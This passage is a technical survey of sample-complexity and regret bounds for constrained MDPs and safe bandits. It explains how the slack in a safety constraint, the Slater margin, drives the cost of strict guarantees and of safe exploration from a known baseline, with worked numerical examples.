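Under the strict requirement, the algorithm tightens the limit by a small amount κ. A policy that meets the tightened limit in the copy meets the true limit only if the estimation error is smaller than κ. With N queries per pair, the error in a policy's total cost is about 1/√(N(1 − γ)³), so N must be about 1/((1 − γ)³κ²).

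The price determines how large κ can be. The tightening loses at most 2κλ in reward, where the factor of 2 again allows for an estimate that is too high. The price in the tightened copy is at most about 2/(ρ(1 − γ)). This is twice the usual ceiling, because tightening and estimation errors can use up half the slack. The proof sets κ = ε(1 − γ)ρ/40, which keeps the loss from tightening to about a tenth of ε. Putting this κ into the formula for N and multiplying by the number of pairs gives

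SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²ρ²)

The strict rate is the relaxed rate divided by (ρ(1 − γ))². Since 1/(1 − γ) is the largest possible total cost, ρ(1 − γ) is the slack as a share of that maximum. Take a robot with 100 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.5, which is 5 percent of the largest possible reward. The relaxed formula gives 1.6 million samples. The strict formula gives 160 million if the slack is 10 percent of the maximum cost and 16 billion if it is 1 percent. The formulas omit constants, so real sample counts would differ, but the ratios show how many more samples the strict guarantee can require.

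The algorithm needs to know ρ to set κ. If ρ is unknown, the learner can first estimate it by ignoring rewards and looking for the policy with the lowest cost. It keeps refining the estimate until the estimated slack is at least nine times the sampling error. Vaswani and colleagues show that this gets within 20 percent of the true ρ with about SA/((1 − γ)³ρ²) samples, which adds little to the total sample count.

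### Why a better algorithm cannot avoid the cost

An upper bound shows that one algorithm succeeds with a certain number of samples, but another might need fewer. Vaswani and colleagues rule this out for the strict requirement by proving a lower bound of the same form, SA/((1 − γ)⁵ε²ρ²). When γ is close to 1 and ε is sufficiently small, every algorithm that meets the requirement with high probability needs at least this many samples on some problem.

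Suppose a learner can choose between two actions. One has a total reward of 10 and a cost 0.5 above the limit, while the other has no reward and a cost 0.5 below the limit. The best policy takes each action half the time, which earns 5 and meets the limit exactly. If the learner overestimates the cost of the safe action by 0.1 and gets everything else right, this policy appears to exceed the limit by 0.05. The learner therefore takes the safe action about 56 percent of the time and earns about 4.4. If the two costs had been 5 above and 5 below the limit, the same mistake would have reduced the reward by only about 0.05.

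The proof puts such a small difference inside a large problem, using a family of SA + 1 almost identical constrained MDPs. Each has many rewarding routes that exceed the limit by about the same amount, and a safe route with no reward and a slack of ρ. The best policy mixes the safe route with the rewarding route that exceeds the limit by the least, because that route needs the least compensation. In one of the MDPs this is a known reference route, and in each of the others a different state-action pair is slightly better than the reference.

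The better pair's advantage is only of order ε(1 − γ)ρ. A learner without a limit could ignore it, because choosing the wrong route would lose far less than ε in reward. With the limit, a learner that takes the wrong route must also take the safe route more often to compensate, which raises the loss above ε. The learner therefore has to find out which member of the family it faces. If it takes too few samples from some pair, the data look almost the same whether or not that pair is the better one, and a learner that usually gets the reference problem right will too often fail on the problem where that pair is better. Each of the SA pairs needs about 1/((1 − γ)³e²) samples, where e = ε(1 − γ)ρ, and multiplying this by SA gives the lower bound.

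All the problems in the family have the same Slater margin, so telling the learner ρ in advance would not help.

### Several limits, long runs and large problems

Most work since 2022 has found the same pattern in other settings. This table gives the rates, with ρ for the Slater margin throughout.

| Setting | Relaxed requirement | Strict requirement | Matching lower bound for the strict rate |
|---|---|---|---|
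| One limit, simulator | SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) | SA/((1 − γ)⁵ε²ρ²) | Yes |
| m limits, simulator | mSA/((1 − γ)³ε²) | m³SA/((1 − γ)⁵ε²ρ²) | No |
| Long-run average, simulator | SA(B + L)/ε² | SA(B + L)/(ε²ρ²) | Partly |
| n known features, simulator | n²/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) | n²/((1 − γ)⁶ε²ρ²) | No |
| Online episodes of H steps | SAH³/ε² | SAH⁵/(ε²ρ²) | Yes |

*Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) gives the rates for several limits. Going from one limit to three multiplies its relaxed bound by 3 and its strict bound by 27. One factor of m, the number of limits, comes from the grid of Lagrange multipliers, which needs an extra dimension for each limit.

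The cubic growth in m, the number of limits, may well be an artifact of the proof. Tightening every limit by κ reduces the reward by at most κ times the sum of the limits' Lagrange multipliers. If a single policy has a slack of ρ on every limit, the upper bound on that sum doesn't grow with m. Buckley and colleagues also cite an earlier strict bound that grows only in proportion to m but has an additional factor of 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, the earlier bound is smaller when there are four or more limits.

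Discounting can be misleading for systems that run indefinitely, such as a sensor network with a cap on average power use, because it gives almost no weight to the distant future. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2025) studies limits on the long-run average instead. In its rates, B bounds the time a policy takes to settle into the states it keeps returning to, and L bounds how much the starting state can affect total reward or cost beyond the long-run average. The upper bounds assume a condition on how much outcomes vary.

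In this setting, any algorithm needs at least SAL/(ε²ρ²) samples in the worst case, even if it chooses its queries as it goes. The corresponding lower bound with B applies only to algorithms that query every pair equally often, so an algorithm that queries the informative pairs more often might do better. Wei and colleagues let the learner draw one policy at random at the start and follow it forever. Even a "strict" solution can therefore leave a system that draws a bad policy permanently over the limit, as long as the average over all possible draws is within the limit.

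A rate proportional to SA is useless when there are too many states to list. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model*, by Liu, Yang and Vaswani (2025), assumes that rewards, costs and transition probabilities are linear in n known features of each state and action. The learner queries only on the order of n state-action pairs, whose features cover all the others, so the number of samples depends on n rather than on the number of states.

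Their general theorem isolates the effect of the safety requirement. If the learner can solve and evaluate problems without a safety limit to within an error f, it loses at most 4f in reward under the relaxed requirement and at most 16f/(ρ(1 − γ)) under the strict one. With a slack of 1 percent of the maximum cost, the strict bound is 400 times the relaxed one. The strict bound also requires f to be at most ρ/6, because with a larger error the tightening could use up too much of the slack. Liu and colleagues conjecture that their strict rate is the best possible in n, ε and ρ, and expect that only the powers of 1/(1 − γ) could be improved.

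When the learner has to discover useful features itself, the known guarantees are weaker. In *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026), the bounds on total regret and total violation over T rounds both grow as T^(3/4)/ρ, where ρ is the slack. The bound on average loss per round therefore shrinks as 1/(ρT^(1/4)), so halving the slack multiplies the number of rounds the bound requires for a given accuracy by 16. This dependence on ρ may come from the method rather than the problem, because the paper proves no matching lower bound, and its guarantee allows small violations, which in the simpler settings removes the dependence on ρ.

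Many learners have no simulator that can start from any state, so they can reach a state only by acting from the start of an episode. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, show that this restriction doesn't worsen the rates. Their algorithm tightens the limit by κ = ρε/(2H) in episodes of H steps. A learner could achieve that tightening by following the most cautious policy in a fraction κ/ρ of episodes and the best policy in the rest. It would lose at most H in reward in each cautious episode, so its average loss would be at most Hκ/ρ = ε/2.

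The lower bound for simulators also applies to online algorithms, because a simulator can generate episodes. An online algorithm that needed fewer samples could therefore be run on a simulator, which would contradict the bound.

Liu and colleagues' strict guarantee applies only to the final policy, so individual training episodes can exceed the limit. The algorithm is designed to underestimate how much rarely tried actions count toward the limit, which makes it more likely to try them. Exceeding the limit during training is harmless for a game-playing program, but a robot working next to people could injure someone.

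### Hard problems and ordinary ones

A matching lower bound shows that some problems are as hard as the formula suggests. Other problems with the same slack can be much easier, and the price is a better indicator of which ones are easier than the slack alone.

In the two-action example, the strict requirement multiplied the number of trials by the square of the price, and the price was as high as it could be. The price stays low in the version where the valuable action costs 1 instead of 0.5. With a slack of 0.02, the best policy there earns about 0.52, and the safe action alone earns 0.50. A learner that knows this can always take the safe action and meet a strict requirement with ε = 0.05 without collecting any samples. The general formula depends only on ε and ρ, so it gives the same number of trials for this problem as for the one that needed a million.

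Uncertainty also reduces reward less when the best safe behavior is well inside the limit. The best dose of drug D, whose benefit levels off early, was 0.18 inside the limit. Doctors could tighten the limit by up to that much without losing any benefit, so a rough estimate of toxicity would be enough.

Jiang and Ye (2024), in *Achieving Õ(1/ε) Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process*, argue that worst-case bounds can be too conservative for specific problems, and give a bound that depends on the problem. The policies that meet the limits, when described by their visit frequencies, form a shape with flat sides and corners, and at least one corner is an optimal policy. Jiang and Ye measure a problem's difficulty by the gap g between the best corner and the others. Once the learner has enough data to identify the best corner, it only has to solve a set of linear equations to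 find that corner's exact position.

The number of samples then grows as 1/(gε), apart from logarithmic factors, instead of 1/ε². Ten times the accuracy therefore requires about ten times the data rather than 100 times. But the bound depends much more heavily on the size of the problem. For problems without limits, Jiang and Ye give a rate of S⁴A/((1 − γ)⁴gε), compared with SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) in the worst case. With 100 states, γ = 0.9 and g = 0.1, their rate is lower only when ε is below about one hundred-millionth. Both rates are upper bounds, and the algorithm may need fewer samples in practice.

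Their guarantee also allows violations of up to ε. It shows that an easy problem can take less data under a relaxed requirement, but not how much of the 1/ρ² penalty remains for the same problem under a strict requirement.

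## Exploring safely from a known baseline

The sample counts in the last section apply to learners that may break the limit while they collect data. Doctors who learn by treating patients may not break it, because even the first patient in a trial must be kept safe.

Researchers study this situation as a bandit problem. In each of T rounds, a learner picks one of K actions and sees a noisy reward and a noisy cost for that action only. It has to divide its rounds between actions it knows little about and actions that have done well so far. The safety limit also requires that in every round, with high probability, the expected cost stay at or below τ.

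In *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs* (multi-armed bandits), Genalti, Stradi and colleagues (2025) name two assumptions that make this requirement attainable: Slater's condition holds, and the learner knows a strictly feasible behavior from the start. *Replicable Constrained Bandits* (2026) also treats Slater's condition as necessary. Without a known safe behavior, the learner's first choice might be unsafe. The baseline also needs slack, because without it the learner could never risk trying anything else.

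### Slack as a budget for exploration

Suppose costs lie between 0 and 1 and the learner knows nothing about a new action. It has to allow for a cost of 1. If it tries the new action with probability p and otherwise uses the baseline, its expected cost could be as high as p + (1 − p)c0. This stays within the limit only if

p ≤ (τ − c0) / (1 − c0)

With a limit of 0.5 and a baseline cost of 0.4, the learner can try the new action with probability 1/6. If the baseline cost is 0.49, the probability drops to 1/51, or about 2 percent. Genalti and colleagues propose an algorithm that starts by giving exactly this probability to all actions other than the baseline combined.

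The share grows as data come in. Once the learner can rule out costs above some level u, it can raise p to (τ − c0)/(u − c0). In the two-action example, the valuable action costs exactly 0.5 and the safe action has a slack of d. If the learner's estimate is right but has a margin of error of e, it has to allow for a cost of 0.5 + e, so

p = d / (d + e)

The learner therefore plays e/d rounds on the safe action for every round on the valuable one. If the margin of error is 1/√N after N trials, these safe rounds add up to about 2√N/d. Each loses 0.5, so the regret is about √N/d. The table gives the results for 10,000 rounds.

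| Slack (d) | Chance of valuable action in first round | Rounds on valuable action | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 29% | 9,060 | 470 |
| 0.10 | 17% | 8,200 | 900 |
| 0.01 | 2% | 1,770 | 4,120 |
| 0.001 | 0.2% | 34 | 4,980 |

A learner that never left the safe action would lose 5,000. Exploration recovers more than four fifths of that loss with a slack of 0.10, less than a fifth with 0.01, and almost nothing with 0.001. The valuable action is equally safe and good in every row, but a learner with little slack can't try it often enough to find that out.

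### Optimistic about reward, pessimistic about cost

With more than two actions, the learner also has to decide which ones to use its budget on. Ordinary bandit algorithms often use optimism, which means rating each action by the highest reward that is plausible given the data and picking the action with the highest rating. Actions with little data get high ratings, so the algorithm tries them, and the ratings of poor actions soon fall.

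Pacchiano and colleagues apply this rule to rewards but estimate costs pessimistically, rating each action by its highest plausible cost. In each round, their algorithm picks the lottery over actions that has the highest optimistic reward while keeping its pessimistic cost within the limit. The baseline always qualifies because the learner knows its cost. The calculation is easy because some lottery over at most two actions is always optimal.

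The hard part is proving that this works. Without a limit, the chosen action's optimistic rating is at least as high as the true reward of the best action, so the loss in each round is at most the amount by which the algorithm overrated its choice. This amount shrinks as data accumulate. With a limit, the best safe behavior may be missing from the permitted lotteries because its cost is still too uncertain, and the algorithm could then choose something worse.

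Pacchiano and colleagues solve this by exaggerating the uncertainty about rewards. Let w be the margin of error for the cost of the best safe behavior, and r* its reward. Its pessimistic cost is at most τ + 2w, so the algorithm can permit a mixture that gives it a share of at least

γ = d / (d + 2w)

and gives the rest to the baseline. This mixture falls short of the best behavior by (1 − γ)(r* − r0). If the algorithm widens its margins of error for rewards by a factor α, the mixture's rating exceeds its true reward by at least γ(α − 1)w. That makes up for the shortfall if

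α ≥ 1 + 2(r* − r0) / (τ − c0)

The value of α doesn't depend on the margin of error w, so the same α works in every round. The learner doesn't know r*, but no reward exceeds 1, so it can use α = 1 + 2(1 − r0)/(τ − c0). With r0 = 0.5, α is 11 when the slack τ − c0 is 0.10 and 101 when the slack is 0.01.

Wider margins mean more overrating, so the regret bound grows in proportion to α. For K unrelated actions it is of order α√(KT), apart from logarithmic factors. Pacchiano and colleagues also treat linear problems, in which n numbers describe each action, such as the doses of n drugs in a combination. Expected reward and expected cost are weighted sums of these numbers, with unknown weights. The regret is then at most of order

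(1 + (1 − r0)/(τ − c0)) × n√T

An ordinary linear bandit algorithm without a limit has a bound of order n√T. The rest is the cost of staying safe.

The baseline's reward matters as much as its slack in this formula. The slack determines how often the learner must fall back on the baseline, and the shortfall in reward determines how much reward the learner loses each time. A baseline with a reward of 0.95 and a slack of 0.02 has a ratio of 2.5, the same as one with a reward of 0.5 and a slack of 0.20.

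The formula can be far too pessimistic when even the best safe behavior earns much less than 1. For drug A, the standard dose has a reward of 0.40 and a slack of 0.02, which gives a ratio of 30. But the best lottery earns only 0.42, and using this value, r*, in place of 1 lowers the ratio to 0.02/0.02 = 1. This matches the ceiling on the multiplier found earlier for the standard dose. The proof works with any upper bound on r*, so doctors who could be sure that no safe treatment helps more than half of patients could replace 1 with 0.5 and lower the ratio from 30 to 5.

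The choice of baseline can also depend on whether the formula uses 1 or the true r*. With 1, the low dose of drug A looks much better than the standard dose, because its ratio is 3.6 and the standard dose's is 30. With the true r*, the standard dose is slightly better, with a ratio of 1 compared with 1.28 for the low dose. A learner that starts with a poor baseline may be able to replace it, since Zuo and Stradi give a method that safely searches for one with more slack.

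If the learner knows that the baseline is safe but not how safe or how good it is, it can measure both by using only the baseline for a while. Pacchiano and colleagues bound the regret from this phase by the larger of (1 − r0)/(τ − c0)² and 1/(1 − r0), times a logarithmic factor. With r0 = 0.5 and a slack τ − c0 of 0.01, the larger term is 5,000.

### A loss that no algorithm can avoid

Pacchiano and colleagues also prove a lower bound. Leaving out constants, every algorithm has a regret of at least

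max(n√T, (1 − r0)/(τ − c0)²)

on some problem, provided the run is long enough. The n√T part comes from ordinary bandit problems without a limit.

The other part comes from two problems that are hard to tell apart. With τ = 0.5, r0 = 0.3 and a slack of 0.02, the construction has these main actions:

| Action | Reward | Cost in problem 1 | Cost in problem 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
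| Risky | 1.0 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Uncertain | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

In problem 1, the uncertain action is useless, because the risky one earns 0.4 more at the same cost. The best policy uses the baseline two thirds of the time and the risky action one third, for a reward of 0.53. In problem 2, the uncertain action is as safe as the baseline and twice as rewarding, so it should replace the baseline in the mixture, which raises the reward to 0.73.

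A learner must try the uncertain action to find out which problem it faces. The two possible costs differ by three times the slack, so the number of trials needed grows as 1/(τ − c0)². In problem 1, each time the learner tries the uncertain action instead of the risky one, it wastes 0.4. In the general construction, this waste is proportional to 1 − r0. A learner that skips the trials does badly in problem 2.

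When the slack is about 1/√T, 1/(τ − c0)² is about T. If the baseline is also mediocre, with r0 at most 0.5, the regret must grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so the learner's average loss does not shrink to zero. In the earlier table, 1/√T is 0.01, and the learner with that slack lost more than four fifths of what it would have lost by never exploring. Whether a margin is thin depends on the length of the run. With the same slack and a million rounds, that learner's average loss would fall from 0.41 to about 0.09 per round.

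The constants in the theorem are small. With r0 = 0.5, a slack of 0.005 and a million rounds, it guarantees a regret of only about 950, or less than 0.001 per round. The theorem proves that a small slack can make learning impossible in the long run, but it is little help in estimating how much a particular learner would lose.

The two bounds also don't match. The upper bound multiplies √T by 1/(τ − c0), while the safety part of the lower bound doesn't grow with T. Pacchiano and colleagues leave open whether the squared slack in the lower bound is the best possible.

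### Losses that change over time

For a harder problem, Genalti and colleagues show that √T divided by the slack is unavoidable. In each round, an adversary who knows everything that has happened so far chooses the loss (the opposite of a reward) of each action, while the costs still come from a fixed distribution. A 2009 result by Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu shows that if an adversary could choose the costs as well, no algorithm could keep both regret and violations from growing in proportion to T.

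Their algorithm first chooses a probability distribution over actions and makes a pessimistic estimate of its cost. If the estimate exceeds the limit, the algorithm mixes in just enough of the baseline to bring it down to the limit. The weight on the baseline is large at first and approaches zero as the cost estimates improve.

For simplicity, the analysis takes the baseline to be the behavior with the most slack, so that d and ρ are equal. Let ℓ be the average loss of the best safe behavior, and let G be the typical difference in loss between the baseline and that behavior, measured as a root mean square. Apart from logarithmic factors, the regret is at most of order

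KG√T/ρ + √(KℓT)/ρ

Genalti and colleagues call the KG√T/ρ term the safety complexity and the other term the bandit complexity, meaning the difficulty of learning which actions are good. Suppose the slack is 0.1, there are 10,000 rounds, and K is ignored. The safety term is then 500 if the baseline is typically 0.5 worse than the best behavior, and 100 if it is only 0.1 worse. The bandit term is 1,000 if the best behavior has a loss of 1 in every round, but only 200 if its average loss is 0.04.

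The safety term plays the same role as the ratio (1 − r0)/(τ − c0), but it uses the actual difference between the baseline and the best behavior instead of the largest possible difference. The term squares these differences, so it also grows in rounds where the baseline does better. A baseline that matches the best behavior on average can therefore still have a large safety term if the two do well in different rounds.

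The lower bound is of order G√T/ρ + √(ℓT). The safety term, G√T/ρ, therefore has to depend on the slack ρ, and only a baseline close to the best behavior can make up for having little slack. The ordinary learning term, √(ℓT), has no 1/ρ factor. Genalti and colleagues conjecture that a better algorithm or proof could remove that factor from the upper bound's learning term too, in which case thin slack would make only the safety part harder.

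### Tests on simulated problems

Pacchiano and colleagues tested their lottery algorithm on random problems with 5, 10 and 20 actions. The baseline had zero reward and zero cost, so its slack equaled the limit, which they set to 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. They averaged results over ten random problems for each setting and report that regret grew inversely with the slack. But lowering the limit also changes which behavior is best, so these tests don't isolate the effect of slack.

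Another test comes closer. It has four actions with rewards of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 and costs of 0, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2. The action with a reward of 0.7 is within every limit tested, from 0.8 down to 0.2, so the best achievable reward never changes. In averages over ten runs, regret still grew as the limit fell, and the algorithm kept to the limit. The theory predicts an increase, since α rises from 3.25 at a limit of 0.8 to 10 at a limit of 0.2. But the best action is exactly on the limit at 0.2 and well inside it at 0.8, which may account for part of the increase. Even the smallest slack here, 0.2, is comfortable, and none of these tests covers the thin margins for which the theory predicts the worst results.

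### When every chosen action must be safe

Lotteries keep only the expected cost within the limit, so they no longer help if the limit applies to each chosen action.

The task is then impossible for unrelated actions, because using the baseline reveals nothing about the others and trying one of them could break the limit. Pacchiano and colleagues show that safe learning is still possible in linear problems where the learner can blend actions. For example, the learner might move a treatment one sixth of the way from the standard combination of doses to a new one. Because the quantity under the safety limit is linear, it also moves one sixth of the way, and the result gives information about the new combination. They require every point on the straight line from the baseline to any other action to be available, a property called star-convexity.

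The exploration budget is the same size as before, but it now limits how far the learner moves toward a risky action instead of how often it takes one. With τ = 0.5 and c0 = 0.4, the learner can go one sixth of the way toward an action that might cost 1. The blended action differs from the baseline by only a sixth as much as the full action does, while the noise is the same, so it takes 36 blended trials to learn as much as from one full trial. Taking the full action with probability one sixth would need six rounds on average. The learner can move further from the baseline as it becomes more certain, and the regret bound is still of order (1 + (1 − r0)/(τ − c0))n√T.

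Blending can fail when costs are not linear, because the cost of a half-and-half blend is then a poor guide to the cost of the full change. The blend also may not be a meaningful action. Pacchiano and colleagues point out that some safe actions may never be reachable, because no safe sequence of trials leads to them.

They compared their algorithm for blends with a safe version of Thompson sampling, which picks actions using randomly drawn guesses about the unknown weights. In ten-dimensional problems with limits of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, their algorithm had lower regret and stayed within the limit in each case, on average over ten runs. The most rewarding action in these problems has a value of about 0.42 on the limited quantity, so the limits of 0.5 and 0.8 don't change the best behavior and only slow down learning.

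Khezeli and Bitar (2020), in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, put the limit on the reward itself. In every round, the expected reward has to stay above a threshold b, which is somewhat lower than the baseline's guaranteed reward b0. They describe the difference b0 − b as an exploration budget. Their algorithm explores by blending a safe action with a random one, and the random part can make up at most a share

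(b0 − b) / (largest possible drop in reward)

of the blend, where the denominator is a worst-case bound over all available actions. Half the budget therefore allows half the share. The algorithm uses the action that looks best only when even a pessimistic estimate of its reward is above b, and it explores whenever it has gathered too little information for the number of rounds so far. Its regret grows no faster than √T log T. The theorem doesn't state how the constant in front depends on the budget.

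In a simulation with two-dimensional actions, the baseline had a reward of 2.24, the best action 2.4, and the threshold was 80 percent of the baseline's reward. This allowed a random share of 22.4 percent. Over 250 runs, the algorithm never fell below the threshold. Khezeli and Bitar compared it with a method that only has to keep its total reward above a fixed fraction of what the baseline would have earned. That method fell below the per-round threshold early on, but it also had lower regret at first because it could explore more freely. The safer algorithm's regret growth slowed later as it needed to explore less.

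The algorithm in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) applies a similar principle to policies with many adjustable parameters. It improves a policy in small steps and tests slightly altered versions along the way. Each step may use up at most half of a conservative estimate of the remaining slack, so steps must shrink near a limit. With high probability, every policy it tries, including the altered versions, stays at least a fixed distance from every limit.

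### Slack at the best action

Amani and colleagues also require every chosen action to be safe, but the margin in their analysis is Δ, the slack of the best safe action. Their learner first explores by picking random actions from a small set that is safe under any plausible weights. It then picks the most promising action among those it can show to be safe.

Regret after the exploration phase has two parts. The first is the usual loss from not knowing which actions are good. The second, called the regret of safety, arises because the learner may not yet be able to show that the best action is safe. If that action's slack, Δ, is positive, the second part disappears once the learner's uncertainty about the action's cost is smaller than Δ, because the action then stays on the permitted list. The exploration phase must last for a number of rounds proportional to 1/Δ², apart from logarithmic factors,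 so a best action with a slack of 0.02 requires 100 times as much exploration as one with a slack of 0.20. The length of this phase hardly depends on T, and total regret still grows like √T.

If Δ is zero, the best action may never get onto the list. After T′ rounds of exploration, an uncertainty of about 1/√T′ remains, and the learner loses roughly that much in each later round. The total is about

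T′ + T/√T′

A longer exploration phase adds regret while it lasts but reduces regret in the later rounds. The two amounts balance when T′ is about T^(2/3), and the total regret then also grows like T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000.

If Δ is unknown, the learner also has to plan for this case, because it can't determine how much exploration is enough. Amani and colleagues suggest estimating Δ during the exploration phase and ending that phase early if the estimate is large. This reduced regret in their simulations of problems with a positive Δ, but they don't prove a better regret bound for it.

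The algorithm of Pacchiano and colleagues keeps a rate of √T even when the best action lies exactly on the limit. It can use blends that come closer and closer to that action, so the action itself never has to be on the permitted list. It also keeps refining its cost estimates throughout the run, whereas in the proof by Amani and colleagues, only the exploration phase determines how accurately the learner knows the safe set. The slower rate of Amani and colleagues may therefore come from their method, and they leave open whether a better one exists. But the learner in their problem has to infer costs from its losses because it never observes them, and Pacchiano and colleagues note that the √T rate carries over to that problem only in special cases.

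## The margin at the start and the margin that can be reached

In the regret bounds of Pacchiano and colleagues, a small starting margin d scales up the part of the regret that grows with the length of the run, T. A learner whose baseline is barely safe would then be at a disadvantage throughout the run, even if there is a much safer behavior it hasn't found yet. In October 2026, Zuo and Stradi showed that the learner can avoid this by first searching for a safer baseline. The search stays within the limit, and the regret it adds doesn't grow with T.

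They study constrained MDPs in which the learner picks a policy at the start of each episode and follows it for H steps. Rewards can change arbitrarily between episodes, but the transition probabilities and average costs stay fixed. The expected total cost must stay within the limit in every episode. The examples below use H = 1, so each episode is a single round, and omit constants and logarithms.

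### Without a search

Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues had already given a safe algorithm for this problem in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024). In each episode it runs either a promising candidate policy or the baseline, with the same mixing rule as in the bandit problems above. They proved an upper bound on regret of order √T/d² and a lower bound of order √T/ρ. With a million rounds, d = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, the lower bound is 10,000 and the upper bound is 10 million, more than a learner could lose by earning nothing.

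Zuo and Stradi first improved the analysis of this algorithm. If the candidate might exceed the limit by e, the mixing rule runs the baseline e/d times as often as the candidate, so the baseline's probability q equals (1 − q)e/d. The factor 1 − q is the probability that the candidate runs, and the learner collects data that shrink e only when the candidate runs. The older proof dropped this factor and later assumed its smallest possible value, about d, which introduced a second 1/d. Keeping the factor makes the sum of (1 − q)e over the whole run grow only like √T, so the regret is at most of order √T/d. In the example, the bound falls from 10 million to 100,000. *Replicable Constrained Bandits* had used the same weighting earlier.

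### Searching for more slack

The new algorithm starts with a phase in which it ignores rewards and looks only for slack. It keeps two estimates.

The optimistic estimate is the most slack any policy could have under the lowest plausible costs and the most favorable plausible transitions. With high probability, it is at least ρ. The policy that attains it becomes the next candidate. The pessimistic estimate is that candidate's slack under the highest plausible costs and the least favorable plausible transitions, so the candidate's true slack is at least this large.

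The search ends when the pessimistic estimate is at least half the optimistic one. The candidate's slack must then be at least ρ/2, although the learner still doesn't know ρ exactly. The search also ends if the baseline's slack, d, is at least half the optimistic estimate, because no policy can then have more than twice the baseline's slack.

Here is how a search might go with τ = 0.5, d = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1. The estimates after the first row are made up.

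| Optimistic estimate of ρ | Pessimistic slack of candidate | Chance of running candidate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | −0.50 | 2% | Continue |
| 0.30 | −0.10 | 9% | Continue |
| 0.14 | 0.03 | 100% | Continue |
| 0.13 | 0.07 | – | Stop |

At first the candidate could have a cost of 1, so the algorithm runs it in only one round out of 51. By the third row the candidate is certainly safe, and the algorithm no longer needs the baseline. It keeps searching because some policy might have a slack of 0.14, more than four times the slack it can guarantee for the candidate. In the last row, the candidate's guaranteed slack is 0.07, more than half of the 0.13 that some policy might have.

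The algorithm then uses the new policy as the baseline for the rest of the run and starts optimizing rewards. If it settles for half of ρ, the bound for this phase at most doubles. If it insisted on 90 percent of the optimistic estimate, it would need estimates about five times as precise, and therefore about 25 times as many trials of candidates.

### What the search costs

The search ends once the gap between the two estimates is ρ/2 or less, so the gap is more than ρ/2 whenever the algorithm runs a candidate. Each run provides data, and Zuo and Stradi show that the gaps over n candidate runs add up to at most about √n. Since each gap is more than ρ/2, nρ/2 must be less than about √n, which limits n to about 1/ρ², or about 100 runs in the example.

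The baseline episodes between candidate runs take longer. By the mixing rule, the expected number of baseline episodes before a candidate runs is at most the gap divided by d. The gaps add up to about √n, or 1/ρ, so there are about 1/(dρ) baseline episodes in total, or 1,000 in the example. The waits get shorter as the estimates improve, so this total is lower than the 10,000 episodes found by assuming the longest possible wait, about 1/d, before each of the 1/ρ² candidate runs.

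The regret over the whole run is therefore at most of order

√T/ρ + 1/(dρ)

compared with √T/d without the search. For a million rounds:

| d | ρ | Without search (√T/d) | Learning after search (√T/ρ) | Search (1/(dρ)) | Total with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 10,100 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 11,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
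| 0.01 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 110,000 |

In the second row, the search reduces the bound from 100,000 to 11,000. In the third, the bound without a search is no better than the loss from earning nothing in every round, and the search reduces it to 2 percent of that loss. In the first and last rows, the baseline is already as safe as any available option, and the search adds a little regret because the learner has to find this out.

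These figures leave out the size of the problem, which matters a great deal here. With S states (counted separately for each step) and A actions, the full bound is

H²S√(AT)/ρ + H²S³A/(dρ)

The search term grows with the cube of the number of states. When d is much smaller than ρ, the bound with a search is lower only after about S⁴A/ρ² episodes. For 100 states, 4 actions and ρ = 0.1, that is 40 billion episodes. The search may well help much sooner in practice, but the paper has no experiments to show when.

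### Why a safe learner cannot do better

Zuo and Stradi prove a lower bound for any algorithm that stays within the limit with high probability on every problem with the given margins. It matches the upper bound in T, d and ρ, but not in the number of states, because the hard problems used in the proof have only one state and three actions. The proof uses two pairs of these problems, one for each term of the bound.

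The first pair resembles the two-action example. The limit is 0.5, and a valuable action has a reward of 1. The baseline has a reward of 0.5, as does a more cautious action with a cost of 0.5 − ρ. In one problem, the valuable action costs exactly 0.5, so the best policy always takes it. In the other, it costs 0.5 + 1/(8√T), which is 0.500125 when T is a million rounds.

A million rounds are too few to tell these costs apart reliably, so a safe learner has to offset the possible excess even when there is none. The cautious action does this in the fewest rounds, but with ρ = 0.1 the learner still has to avoid the valuable action in about 1,250 rounds (0.125 percent), for a regret of about 620. With ρ = 0.01 the regret is about 6,200. Knowing the cautious action's cost from the start wouldn't help, because the uncertainty is about the valuable action. This is why the √T term depends on ρ and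 not on d.

The second pair is about finding the safer action in the first place. With d = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, it looks like this:

| Action | Reward | Cost in problem 1 | Cost in problem 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| First alternative | 1 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Second alternative | 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

One alternative is safe and the other is dangerous, but the learner doesn't know which. If it divides its trials evenly between them, their average cost is 0.55 in both problems. It can then spend at most a sixth of its rounds on them, since 1/6 × 0.55 + 5/6 × 0.49 = 0.50. An uneven split would be worse in one of the two problems. In general, the largest share of rounds that is safe in both problems is 2d/(ρ + 2d), or roughly 2d/ρ when d is small.

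Each alternative's two possible costs differ by 3ρ, so the learner needs about 1/ρ² trials to tell the problems apart. At a share of d/ρ, collecting them takes about

(1/ρ²) / (d/ρ) = 1/(dρ)

rounds. The learner spends most of these on the baseline and earns nothing from it.

Because its constant is tiny, this part of the proof guarantees a regret of only 1/(1152dρ), which is less than 1 in this example, while the search term in the upper bound is 1,000. So the result shows how the regret from searching grows as the margins shrink, but is of little use for predicting its size.

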